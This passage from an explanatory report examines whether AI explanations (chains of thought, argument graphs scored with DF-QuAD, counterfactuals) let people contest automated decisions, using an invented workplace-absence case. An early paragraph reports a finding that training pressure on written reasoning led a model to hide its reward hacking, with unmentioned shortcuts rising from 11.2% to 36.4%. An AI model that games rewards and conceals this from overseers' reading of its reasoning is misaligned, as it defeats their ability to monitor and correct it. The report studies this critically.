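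The employee needs to know whether her explanation is incomplete or false to decide whether it is worth arguing with. Zaman and Srivastava are right that she cannot learn this from hint tests alone. But an employer who presents the text as the reason for the decision should have checked that it was, and Zaman and Srivastava's reply does not refute Barez and colleagues on that point.

Training can make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report about a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage, terms related to reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of such shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.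 Similarly, if an employer trained the absence program never to write about an employee's past Mondays, its explanations might stop mentioning them while its decisions stayed the same.

### Checking each step against a source

A reviewer can also judge whether the written reasoning is good, regardless of how the model reached its answer. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for programs that check reasoning in this way. It contains 1,002 chains of thought by three language models, divided into 3,360 steps. The questions come from StrategyQA and three other datasets, one of which asks for commonsense estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

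Annotators went through each chain as follows:

1. They decided whether the step was relevant to the question. An irrelevant step did not count against the chain.
2. They decided whether it stated a fact about the world, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both.
3. For a fact, they read up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and noted whether these supported it fully, supported it in part, contradicted it or did neither.
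4. For an inference, they judged whether it followed from the earlier steps, on the assumption that the facts in those steps were true.

As with Entailer's separate scores, this makes it easier to locate an error. In one chain, the premises are that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and the conclusion is that Texas has more. The inference is correct, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

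Only 200 of the 1,002 chains (20%) were correct in every step. Annotators judged 1,063 of the 1,250 inferences correct, but they found full support for at most 864 of the 1,979 factual steps. Many of the other factual steps may be true, because three encyclopedia paragraphs won't cover everything. The language models were much weaker than current ones, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how well a model would do today.

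The missing sources are a bigger problem for a commonsense system. Encyclopedias rarely contain the fact that people who land at 6 in the morning can usually be at work by 9, and none records when this employee landed. A checker would have to mark both steps "unsupported". The right source for her landing time is the employee or her boarding pass, so the check would at least show the employer what to ask her.

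People also disagreed about the labels. Their agreement was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, where 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues moved another 224 chains with especially low agreement into a separate set of borderline cases. The automatic checkers they tested had particular trouble deciding whether an inference was correct.

More recent work has used language models to judge individual steps. Arcuschin and colleagues found solutions to hard mathematics problems in which a model reached the right answer by a plainly illogical step, without the solution mentioning the gap. When they showed the step to the same model in a separate session, it classified the step as illogical. A second check by the same model can therefore catch some bad reasoning that the first explanation presents with confidence. But this was a check of logic in mathematics, which requires no outside source. Language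 models verify entailment trees poorly because they fill in gaps, and they could easily do the same with everyday assumptions.

Even a perfect checker could not show whether an explanation is faithful, because it compares each step with a source or with earlier steps, not with what happened inside the model. It would accept the statement that 144 is 12 times 12, which is true and relevant, even though the model could reach its answer without it. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next calculation without comment. A checker would reject the false step, although the model did not use that number to get its answer.

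In the absence case, the boarding pass, the employee's address and the attendance record could support every line of the program's explanation, even if the program marked the absence unexcused only because it fell on a Monday. To check whether the day mattered, the employer could run the case again with all the dates shifted so that the absence falls on a Wednesday.

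## Argumentative language models: evidence a person can change

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may have had little effect on that answer. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* by using a fixed formula to make the final decision. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and the formula uses the scores to accept or reject the claim. Someone who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the formula recalculates the result.

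The method comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that support or attack each other and uses set rules to work out which conclusions to accept. The field is more than thirty years old, but *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually had to prepare its arguments and rules by hand for each subject. Language models can now write the arguments for them.

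### From a claim to a decision

The program handles a claim in five steps:

1. It asks the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
2. In a larger version, it also asks for one argument supporting and one attacking each of these, which makes seven statements including the claim.
3. It asks the model to score each argument between 0 and 1, according to how true it is and how well it supports or attacks the statement above it.
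4. It gives the claim a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim.
5. It calculates the claim's final strength and accepts the claim if this is above 0.5.

The formula in the last step is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attacks on a statement into one number, *A*, and all the supports into another, *S*:

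*A* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × … × (1 − *a*ₙ)

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × … × (1 − *s*ₘ)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the strengths of the *n* attacking arguments, and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the strengths of the *m* supporting ones. If there are no attacks, *A* is 0, and if there are no supports, *S* is 0. The final strength σ then depends on the starting score τ and on which side is stronger:

σ = τ + (1 − τ) × (*S* − *A*) if *S* is at least as large as *A*

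σ = τ − τ × (*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger

The difference between the two sides moves the score part of the way towards 1 or 0, so the result stays between them. The program starts with the arguments at the bottom, which keep their starting scores, and works up to the claim.

Suppose the absent employee's message also mentions that she was sick on the plane, and the program has to judge the claim "She could have worked on Monday". With invented scores, the supporting argument is that her flight landed three hours before work started (0.6), and the attacking argument is that she was too ill to work (0.9). From a neutral start, the result is

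σ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.35

The program rejects the claim, which is what the employee wants. Her manager then objects that the only evidence of illness is her own message, and cuts the score of the attack to 0.5. Now the support is stronger:

σ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55

The program accepts the claim, and she has an unexcused absence. The method helps whoever is allowed to change the numbers, who may not be the person affected.

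The employee can respond by sending a doctor's note, which the program adds as a new argument supporting the statement that she was ill, with a score of 0.8. That statement's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the claim's strength falls back to 0.35. The manager's 0.5 is still in the record, but the note outweighs it.

She could also attack the claim directly, for example by pointing out that no trains left the airport before 10. If this argument scored 0.4 and there were no doctor's note, the two attacks would combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The claim would then score 0.45 and the program would reject it, although neither attack alone is as strong as the support.

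This way of combining arguments lets someone inflate an attack's score by repeating it in different words. Three wordings of the same attack, each with a score of 0.5, combine to 0.875. A reviewer therefore has to check that each new argument isn't a rewording of an earlier one.

### Two guarantees about direction

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has two properties that make its results contestable. Both depend on whether an argument counts for or against the claim. An argument counts for the claim if the path from it up to the claim contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and against the claim if the number is odd. The doctor's note supports a statement that attacks the claim, so its path contains one attack and it counts against the claim.

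Let *Q* be the original set of arguments and scores, *Q*′ the changed set, and σ(*Q*) and σ(*Q*′) the claim's final strength in each. The properties are:

- Base score contestability: if the only change is a higher starting score for one argument, then σ(*Q*′) ≥ σ(*Q*) when that argument is for the claim, and σ(*Q*′) ≤ σ(*Q*) when it is against.
- Argument relation contestability: the same inequalities hold if the only change is one additional argument.

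Strengthening or adding an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and strengthening or adding one against it never raises it. The proof follows the path from the argument up to the claim. A stronger support can't weaken the statement above it, and a stronger attack can't strengthen it, so each attack on the path reverses the direction of the effect, and a second attack restores it. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its score from zero.

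Neither property guarantees that a successful challenge will reverse the decision. If the manager had cut the attack only from 0.9 to 0.7, the claim's strength would have risen from 0.35 to 0.45, and the program would still have rejected the claim.

A challenge may have no effect, because the inequalities allow the claim's strength to stay the same. If two arguments attack a claim and one of them scores 1, their combined strength is 1 whatever the other scores, so changing the other does nothing. Freedman and colleagues show that a different formula, the quadratic energy model, satisfies stricter inequalities, under which such a change does move the result, except at the end of the scale. The effect can still be small. With that formula, the manager's cut from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the claim's strength from about 0.459 to 0.505.

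The guarantees still go beyond what a chain of thought or a correctable system such as TeachMe can offer. In TeachMe, a user's true statement could turn a right answer into a wrong one. With DF-QuAD, an argument entered on one side can't help the other. But an irrelevant argument still counts unless its score is zero. If the employee entered the correct spelling of the airline's name as an attack and the model gave it a score of 0.3, the attack would strengthen her case.

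### Mixed accuracy

To test the method, Freedman and colleagues turned questions from existing tests into three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. StrategyClaim, based on StrategyQA, is the closest to common sense because its claims depend on unstated knowledge.

The paper compares the argumentative method with three simpler ones that use the same language model. These were to ask the model whether the claim was true, to ask for its confidence and accept the claim if that was above 50%, and to have it write a chain of thought before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on StrategyClaim for all seven main models, and on MedClaim for GPT-4o, which was tested only on MedClaim. For the argumentative method, the first figure is for the version with two arguments and the second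 is for the version with six.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Confidence only | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, StrategyClaim | 60 | 61 | 68 | 58 / 61 | 62 / 60 |
| Mixtral, StrategyClaim | 68 | 67 | 64 | 62 / 66 | 68 / 70 |
| Gemma 7B, StrategyClaim | 55 | 56 | 58 | 56 / 59 | 57 / 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, StrategyClaim | 71 | 71 | 72 | 65 / 67 | 71 / 70 |
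| Llama 3 8B, StrategyClaim | 61 | 59 | 65 | 54 / 53 | 61 / 58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | 73 | 70 | 72 | 56 / 57 | 70 / 67 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 / 67 | 74 / 75 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 / 76 | 83 / 80 |

On StrategyClaim, the argumentative method was the most accurate for only two of the seven models, by one or two points. Across all three sets, it was the most accurate in 6 of 22 combinations of model and claim set. With 500 claims, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, so Freedman and colleagues can fairly call the method's accuracy comparable with that of chain of thought. But this holds only when the model supplies the claim's starting score. With a neutral starting score, where only the arguments determine the result, accuracy fell by about ten points for GPT-4o on the medical claims and for GPT-4o mini on StrategyClaim.

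This seems to be because most of the accuracy comes from the model's initial confidence in the claim. In the "confidence only" column, GPT-4o mini got 74% of StrategyClaim right, and adding arguments gave 74% or 75%. The arguments did help in some cases, such as Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, where accuracy rose from 77% to 81%.

All these models are old now. Freedman and colleagues thought the GPT-4o result might mean that even powerful models are not very good at writing and scoring arguments without special training. Stronger models may be better at it.

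### A transparent formula with opaque inputs

Freedman and colleagues say that their explanations are faithful in the same way as the rules in a decision tree, because the program computes its decision from the explanations. This is true of the last step. Given the arguments and scores, anyone with a calculator can reproduce the result and work out what a different score would produce. By contrast, researchers who tested chains of thought had to delete or rewrite the text and then guess what the model's new output meant.

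But the formula uses only the scores and the links between arguments. If someone replaced the sentence about the employee's illness with nonsense and left the score at 0.9, the result would still be 0.35. The wording can affect the result only through the score, and nobody can see why the model gave 0.9. A remark by her manager in the same file might have influenced the score without appearing in the arguments.

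Freedman and colleagues criticise Entailer for relying on an opaque model to judge whether a conclusion follows. Their own method has the same weakness, because it uses an opaque model to score how well an argument supports a claim. Its advantage is that a person can overrule the score.

The claim's starting score is harder to defend when the model sets it, because no argument explains it. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain ends with a score of 0.75. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. For DF-QuAD to give that result, the starting score must have been about 0.71, so the program would have accepted the claim without either argument. In the absence case, a starting score of 0.8 would raise the result from 0.35 to 0.56 with the same arguments. An employer who wants the result to depend on the arguments should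 use the neutral starting score and accept some loss of accuracy.

The scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. In pilot tests with different wordings of the argument and score prompts, average accuracy ranged from 59.1% to 67.5% when the model also supplied the starting score.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares this way of scoring with three more complex methods, which have the model write several versions of an argument and measure how well the versions agree. Zhou and colleagues tested three small models on the same sets of claims and found that asking for a score was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 configurations. The difference was large in some of them. With Gemma 2, a neutral start and two arguments, accuracy on StrategyClaim was 65.6% when the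 program asked for scores and between 46.4% and 52.6% with the other methods. Converting the other methods' results to a scale from 0 to 1 may have put them at a disadvantage, and Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The best of four methods can still produce unreliable scores. *Belief Engine* (2026) compares a language model's strength scores with crowd ratings of argument quality. The model identified which side an argument was on in 94 of 97 cases, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.089 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. A classifier reached 0.720. The ratings don't measure truth, so the model's scores could still be useful for judging claims. But if a model can identify an argument's side but not its strength, the employee has good reason to dispute a score of 0.9.

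Other systems handle the scores differently. *ART* (2026) has the model compare arguments in pairs to calibrate their scores. ArgRAG, which takes its evidence from retrieved documents, gives everything a starting score of 0.5, according to *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026). That removes the model's estimate of how strong each piece of evidence is, but a boarding pass would get the same starting score as a rumour.

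The formula is the only part sure to give the same result from the same inputs. The language model writes its arguments with some randomness, so running the same claim again may produce different arguments and scores. An audit trail has to include the original arguments and scores, or a reviewer who reruns the claim may examine different ones.

### Who may change a score, and on what proof

In another example from Freedman and colleagues, the program rejects a true claim from StrategyClaim. A user points out a fallacy in the attacking argument and cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.5, and the program then accepts the claim. But the user could have cut the score of a sound argument just as easily, because the formula does not connect the size of a change to the evidence for it.

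There is also no obvious reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.7. In the absence case, the manager wins if the score is below 0.6 and loses if it is above. A score of 0.59 gives a final strength of 0.505, and 0.61 gives 0.495, so a difference nobody could justify would decide whether the absence was excused. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, raise a related problem for systems that rank several options by such scores. They want to prevent small changes in the evidence from drastically reordering the options, but say it is unclear whether existing formulas do this.

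A person can also work backwards from the result they want. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) developed an algorithm that adjusts the weights on the links between arguments until a chosen statement reaches a desired strength. They tested it on artificial examples, some modelled on systems that recommend films. It makes sense for viewers to adjust film recommendations to their own taste, but in a dispute about an absence, either side could use the algorithm to find which weights to argue for, whether or not they had proof.

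*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements for contestability: the system must explain itself, the person who objects must give grounds, the system must interact with that person, and it must be able to correct whatever they successfully challenge. For example, if a bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's career breaks, she might show that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. DF-QuAD provides a way to make corrections, but someone else has to decide whether the grounds are good enough.

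An employer using the formula would therefore need a procedure for changing scores. The employee could propose a change and attach her evidence, and someone with no stake in the result could decide the new score. The audit trail would record the old and new scores, the evidence, and the name of the person who decided. The manager should have to follow the same procedure to lower the score for her illness.

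*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a tool for building arguments from documents, lets a language model propose changes to an argument, but a change takes effect only when a person accepts it. The tool records where each statement came from and whether someone has confirmed, questioned or rejected it.

Vink and colleagues also tested GroundWork with four experts, who distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which depends on factors such as authority, credibility and how recent it is. The scores in an argumentative language model mix the two, because the program prompts for one number for both truth and relevance. If the score for the employee's illness drops to 0.5, she can't tell whether someone doubts that she was ill or thinks that she could have worked anyway. She would need a doctor's note to answer the first objection and perhaps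 a description of her job to answer the second. Formulas with weighted links can separate truth from relevance by using the score for how believable an argument is and the weight for how much it matters.

### Few tests with people

Freedman and colleagues planned to test whether people could use the method to correct mistakes, but did not do so. Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) have since put a version online, which they describe in *ArgLLM-App*. The app shows the arguments as boxes joined by lines. Users can change a score with a slider, add arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. Dejl, Gorur and Toni limited the display to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users. The app is a prototype for one user at a time, and they report no user study.

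The GroundWork study is the closest later test, but it concerned a different system. Its four participants were experts from consulting, product development, law and immunology who were assembling arguments, whereas the employee would be disputing a decision somebody else made about her.

Vasileiou and colleagues say such studies should ask how easily people can find and correct mistakes, whether people and systems together make fewer errors than either alone, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the task without help. Checking could well take longer in the absence case, where a clerk can read the employee's message and phone her in five minutes.

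The employee might also not know what to do with a score. She can easily say "I was ill", but explaining why her illness should count as 0.9 is much harder. She would probably be better served by a form on which she marks only whether each argument is true and relevant, and a reviewer then turns her answers into numbers.

### Contesting one case or every later one

Leofante and colleagues distinguish three things a person can contest. In their loan example, a program refuses anyone who has not been continuously employed, and it treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could contest the refusal itself. She could also contest the reasoning in her case by objecting that parental leave shouldn't count as a break. A bank manager or regulator could contest the definition of continuous employment used for every applicant.

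They argue that many explanations support only the shallowest kind of challenge. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, doesn't show the steps that led to the refusal, and such methods tend not to account for the possibility that the decision was wrong. They think computational argumentation can provide explanation, interaction and correction within one framework.

They support this with separate pieces of research and acknowledge that combining these into a complete system would take considerable engineering. The word "needs" in their title is also stronger than their argument supports. The program in their loan example has three logical rules, which a reasoner like s(CASP) could run and a person could edit. Argumentation has a clearer advantage when there are considerations on both sides and no rule settles the matter.

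An argumentative language model lets people contest only the decision at hand. If the employee persuades her employer that three hours is not enough to get from the airport to work, the program may repeat the original argument for the next person on the same flight. Dejl, Williams and Toni call this local contestability in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026). Their system, ArgEval, has global contestability, meaning a challenge to one decision can also improve later ones.

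ArgEval generates its arguments once, before any cases arrive. A language model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and produces scored arguments for and against each one, along with a condition for when each argument applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient's score for general functioning is below 50. When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts, the program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD combines the scores of those that remain. Because all cases share the same arguments, changing one affects every later case to which it applies.

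Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines and 360 invented patients, who covered every combination of a few features such as age and tumour location. For each patient, they labelled each of nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The table shows the percentage of these 3,240 labels that each method's score matched. The ranges cover the versions of each method that they tried.

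| Method | With gpt-oss-20b | With Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.75 | 86.30 |
| New arguments for each patient | 84.29 to 86.76 | 82.16 to 86.17 |
| Shared arguments (ArgEval) | 44.32 to 84.85 | 62.84 to 88.18 |

The best version of ArgEval had the highest score of all, but the worst matched fewer than half of the labels. Dejl and colleagues suggest that results vary so much because a flaw in the shared arguments affects every patient. ArgEval also takes much less computation to run, since the model only has to extract the facts of each case. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the language model alone.

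They then corrected one version after looking at a single patient, for whom it had ranked a strong course of radiotherapy and an operation above a more suitable drug. They raised the scores of arguments against the radiotherapy, lowered the scores of arguments for it, and reworded two descriptions so that the program would detect when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. Across all patients, the match rate rose from 80.09% to 87.84%, or about 250 more matching labels.

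This shows that one correction can fix many cases, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the patient, knew the correct labels, and measured the improvement on the same set. The invented patients differed in only a few features, so many would have shared the same error. The measure was also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 matched "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and one between 0 and 0.5 matched "not recommended", so the correction only had to bring the radiotherapy score just below 0.5.

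Dejl and colleagues did not test what happens when a correction is wrong, though a wrong correction would spread in the same way as a right one. The direction of its effect is predictable, because DF-QuAD guarantees that a stronger argument against a treatment never raises that treatment's score, even for patients who should receive it.

Shared corrections would have helped with the cartoon in Meta's image bank, where each successful appeal undid only one removal. As with TeachMe's memory, an employer would have to decide which corrections apply to everyone, and keep dated copies of the shared arguments. If the employee shows that the journey from the airport normally takes three hours, the shared argument about landing at 6 should change, and someone with authority over the absence rules should approve the change.

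Even then, changing an argument in June doesn't help colleagues whose absences the program marked unexcused in May unless somebody reruns their cases.

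## When evidence is enough to overturn a decision

An argument graph shows how a result would change if somebody accepted the employee's doctor's note, but not whether the note is good enough to excuse her absence. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that decision makers should reverse a decision when the evidence shows that it fails by their own principles. Most disputes are settled by negotiation rather than in court, so it helps to argue from principles the other side already accepts. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the usual explanations from AI research rarely justify a reversal by this standard.

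### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank cannot observe *y* in advance, so it relies on features *x*, such as her income and debts. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with these features repays, and the bank lends only when this is above a threshold τ, then her features warrant the decision

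*d*(*x*) = 1 (lend) if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

The bank does not know *p*, and its file on her may contain mistakes. It has a trained model *p̂* and recorded features *x̃*, so its actual decision is

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*, as when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. It is epistemically contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*), meaning the bank misjudged what the applicant's true features warrant. If the bank refuses an applicant with very poor finances who is about to win the lottery, the decision is contestable only in the normative sense, and no bank could be expected to know about the win.

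"Normative" here refers to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are good. These definitions leave out the complaint that the threshold is too strict and the employee's complaint that the absence rule is unfair.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Many explanation methods, such as counterfactual explanations, vary a model's inputs and watch its output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) does this to approximate the model around one case with a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. Anchors does it to look for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes in similar cases.

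People can compare such explanations with their own rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues worked out what a conflict between the two would prove if the rule of thumb were correct and some technical conditions held:

| Explanation | Rule of thumb it contradicts | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The model decides some nearby case wrongly |
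| LIME | More of a good thing, such as income, should not lower the chance of a loan | The model's probability is wrong for some nearby case |
| Anchors | Certain facts are reason enough for a loan | The model decides some nearby case wrongly |

A model trained on 1,000 German credit records rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. It looks absurd to refuse the smaller loan and approve the larger one, but the mistake could be the approval.

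In one of their counterexamples, the true probability of repayment equals a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while an applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. (The original example uses 0.25, which falls exactly on the threshold.) The two are so similar that they should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But the bank should refuse both, because their true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the error the first applicant has found doesn't justify overturning her refusal.

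The same model shows the weakness of LIME. At *x* = 0.6, the estimated probability falls as *x* rises, so LIME gives *x* a negative weight, even though the true probability rises. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

Rules of thumb, such as treating similar cases alike, can also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be alike in every other way, but only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Since most models make errors somewhere, evidence of an error in a similar case justifies looking more closely at a decision but is a poor reason to reverse it.

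### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. With other choices, a bank would have had a different model that performed about as well. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an applicant has grounds to contest the bank's decision if such models give different results for her.

Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same process, and six refuse her while four approve her. If her features warrant a refusal, four models are wrong. If they warrant a loan, six are wrong. Either way, at least four of the ten are wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is

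min(6/10, 4/10) = 0.4

This assumes that the bank has her features right, that its own model is a random draw from the same process as the other ten, and that it has no good reason to think its model is better than the others. Ten models are also a small sample, and the estimate is too low on average. If all possible models were evenly divided, the true bound would be 0.5, but any sample that did not split five to five would give a lower estimate.

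The 0.4 is the chance that a model drawn at random would misjudge her, before anyone knows what that model decided. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if her features warranted a loan, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of that. Freiesleben and colleagues list disagreement between models among the evidence that can warrant a reversal, but a six-to-four split in favour of refusal seems a better reason for a person to review her case than for the bank to grant the loan. Even a unanimous decision could be wrong, since ten models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

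They advise choosing models at random, without regard to the person's own data, and telling the person how far those models disagreed. An employer that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it ten times. It could ask the same model ten times, but this would measure how much one model's answers vary, not how far retrained models disagree.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

Wrong information about a person is a more direct ground for reversal. For example, a bank may have attached a court judgment to an applicant who shares a name with the person it concerns. If the applicant can prove what the correct information is, and the bank's model would decide differently with it, the decision is epistemically contestable. The proof assumes that the model is correct, which the bank can hardly deny while it still uses the model. To find out whether an error changed the decision, people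 need to see the data held about them and to try a limited number of other inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

An applicant who relies on this argument treats the model as sound, but if she also points to disagreement between models, she casts doubt on it. She can therefore make both arguments only as alternatives, as lawyers often do.

A decision can also be wrong because the model never asked about something important. If a professor accuses a student of using AI to write an essay, her dated drafts may clear her even though a detection program had no place to enter them. Let *e* be such extra facts. They overrule the decision if

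*d*(*x*) ≠ *d*(*x*, *e*)

where *d*(*x*, *e*) is the decision that the features and the extra facts warrant together.

Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also prove that a decision maker who knows the true probabilities makes no more wrong decisions on average with extra facts than without them. But this result holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have an 85% chance. The bank lends to all of them and makes 15 mistakes. Then suppose new facts show that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 each have a 70% chance. The bank refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 35 mistakes. The principle still holds if we count the cost of mistakes instead of their number. A threshold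 of 80% implies that a default costs four times as much as a missed good customer, so the total cost falls from 60 to 35.

In practice, the bank will rarely have a model that can evaluate whatever evidence an applicant sends in, so the applicant has to explain why the new facts change her chances enough to overturn the decision, and negotiate with the bank.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all this evidence already. The right to express a point of view could cover extra facts, and the right to an explanation could cover what-if access and disagreement between models. They also say that standard explanations alone should not count as adequate compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough, although the Court was describing what a company must explain, not what would reverse a decision.

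### Where an evidence chain fits

The proofs about counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors cover explanations of how a prediction varies with its inputs. They do not cover chains of premises, so applying the framework to the absence case is an inference from it, not one of its results.

The theorem about wrong features helps the employee who landed in the evening only if the program first extracts a landing time and then decides from it. In that case, "6 in the morning" is a false feature, and the employer can correct it and run the case again. If the program decides directly from her message, the input is accurate but the model interprets it incorrectly. The theorem then doesn't apply, because it assumes that the model is correct, and she would have to present the boarding pass as new evidence. An employer can avoid this problem by recording the extracted facts as separate inputs.

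For the employee who was sick on the plane, the illness is a missing fact that may be grounds for overturning the decision. A doctor may also be able to confirm whether she was fit on Monday, whereas nobody can yet observe whether the loan applicant will repay. Her evidence could therefore show that the decision was wrong in the normative sense too.

In both cases the document is the ground for reversing the decision, and the chain only helps her identify which document to look for. She can't learn from a single model's chain that other equally good models would have excused the absence.

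### Enough to reopen a case

Evidence that is too weak to reverse a decision can still be strong enough to prompt a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish these two standards and adopt the lower one. In their view, information makes a decision contestable if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review. Counterfactuals are more likely to meet this standard, and Huang and Grote test them on several kinds of mistake.

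In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If a counterfactual tells her the ratio she would have needed, she can find the error by calculating that hers is already lower. Because she checks the explanation against her own records rather than a rule of thumb, she can find more than a nearby error. But the bank might just as easily give her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be easier for the bank to show her its data and ask whether they are correct.

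In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, and patients with thalassaemia tend to have too much iron. The model relies on a default, and he is an exception to it. Telling him that the prediction would change if he were not vegan helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the default doesn't fit his case.

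Counterfactuals are most powerful against discrimination, a moral ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to overturn a decision, because nobody has to know what decision the applicant's other features warranted. Other cases, such as Kyle Behm's, need more evidence. Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. A counterfactual could establish that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his condition lowered his score and had little bearing on the job.

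Many counterfactuals are true of any decision, so it is hard to find the right one. Advice for next time should mention things a person can change, but a challenge often depends on things she can't, such as her race or age. A program might reject a woman who isn't white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, and accept her if both were. With ten such features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can choose ones that don't support a challenge.

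Huang and Grote therefore want people to put their own questions to the model, much like the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. The number of questions has to be limited, because many answers together can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes. They admit that this is expensive and do not say how much cost is acceptable.

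### When the policy is the problem

Some objections concern the policy behind a program. Schmude and colleagues explored these objections in interviews with experts from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They then discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency used to flag possible welfare fraud, taking the roles of both the agency and an invented recipient.

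The experts distinguished explaining how a system works from justifying why an institution uses it and on what authority. Only the justification addresses whether the decision is legitimate. They also distinguished individual challenges from group challenges, and court proceedings from alternatives such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Several thought that individual appeals do little to change a bad system and that group challenges have a better chance, although these are not well developed in EU law. They expected explanations and appeals to fail when the system's purpose is to punish people, when it disproportionately targets vulnerable groups, or when people can't find a way to complain outside court.

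Most of the experts knew the judicial routes well and the non-judicial ones poorly. Schmude and colleagues recommend ensuring that non-judicial routes exist, opening design decisions to public debate, and combining supervision by regulators with direct oversight by the people affected. One expert warned that an agency that did all this properly would be overwhelmed by complaints. These views come from people who write and study rules for AI, and no welfare recipients took part.

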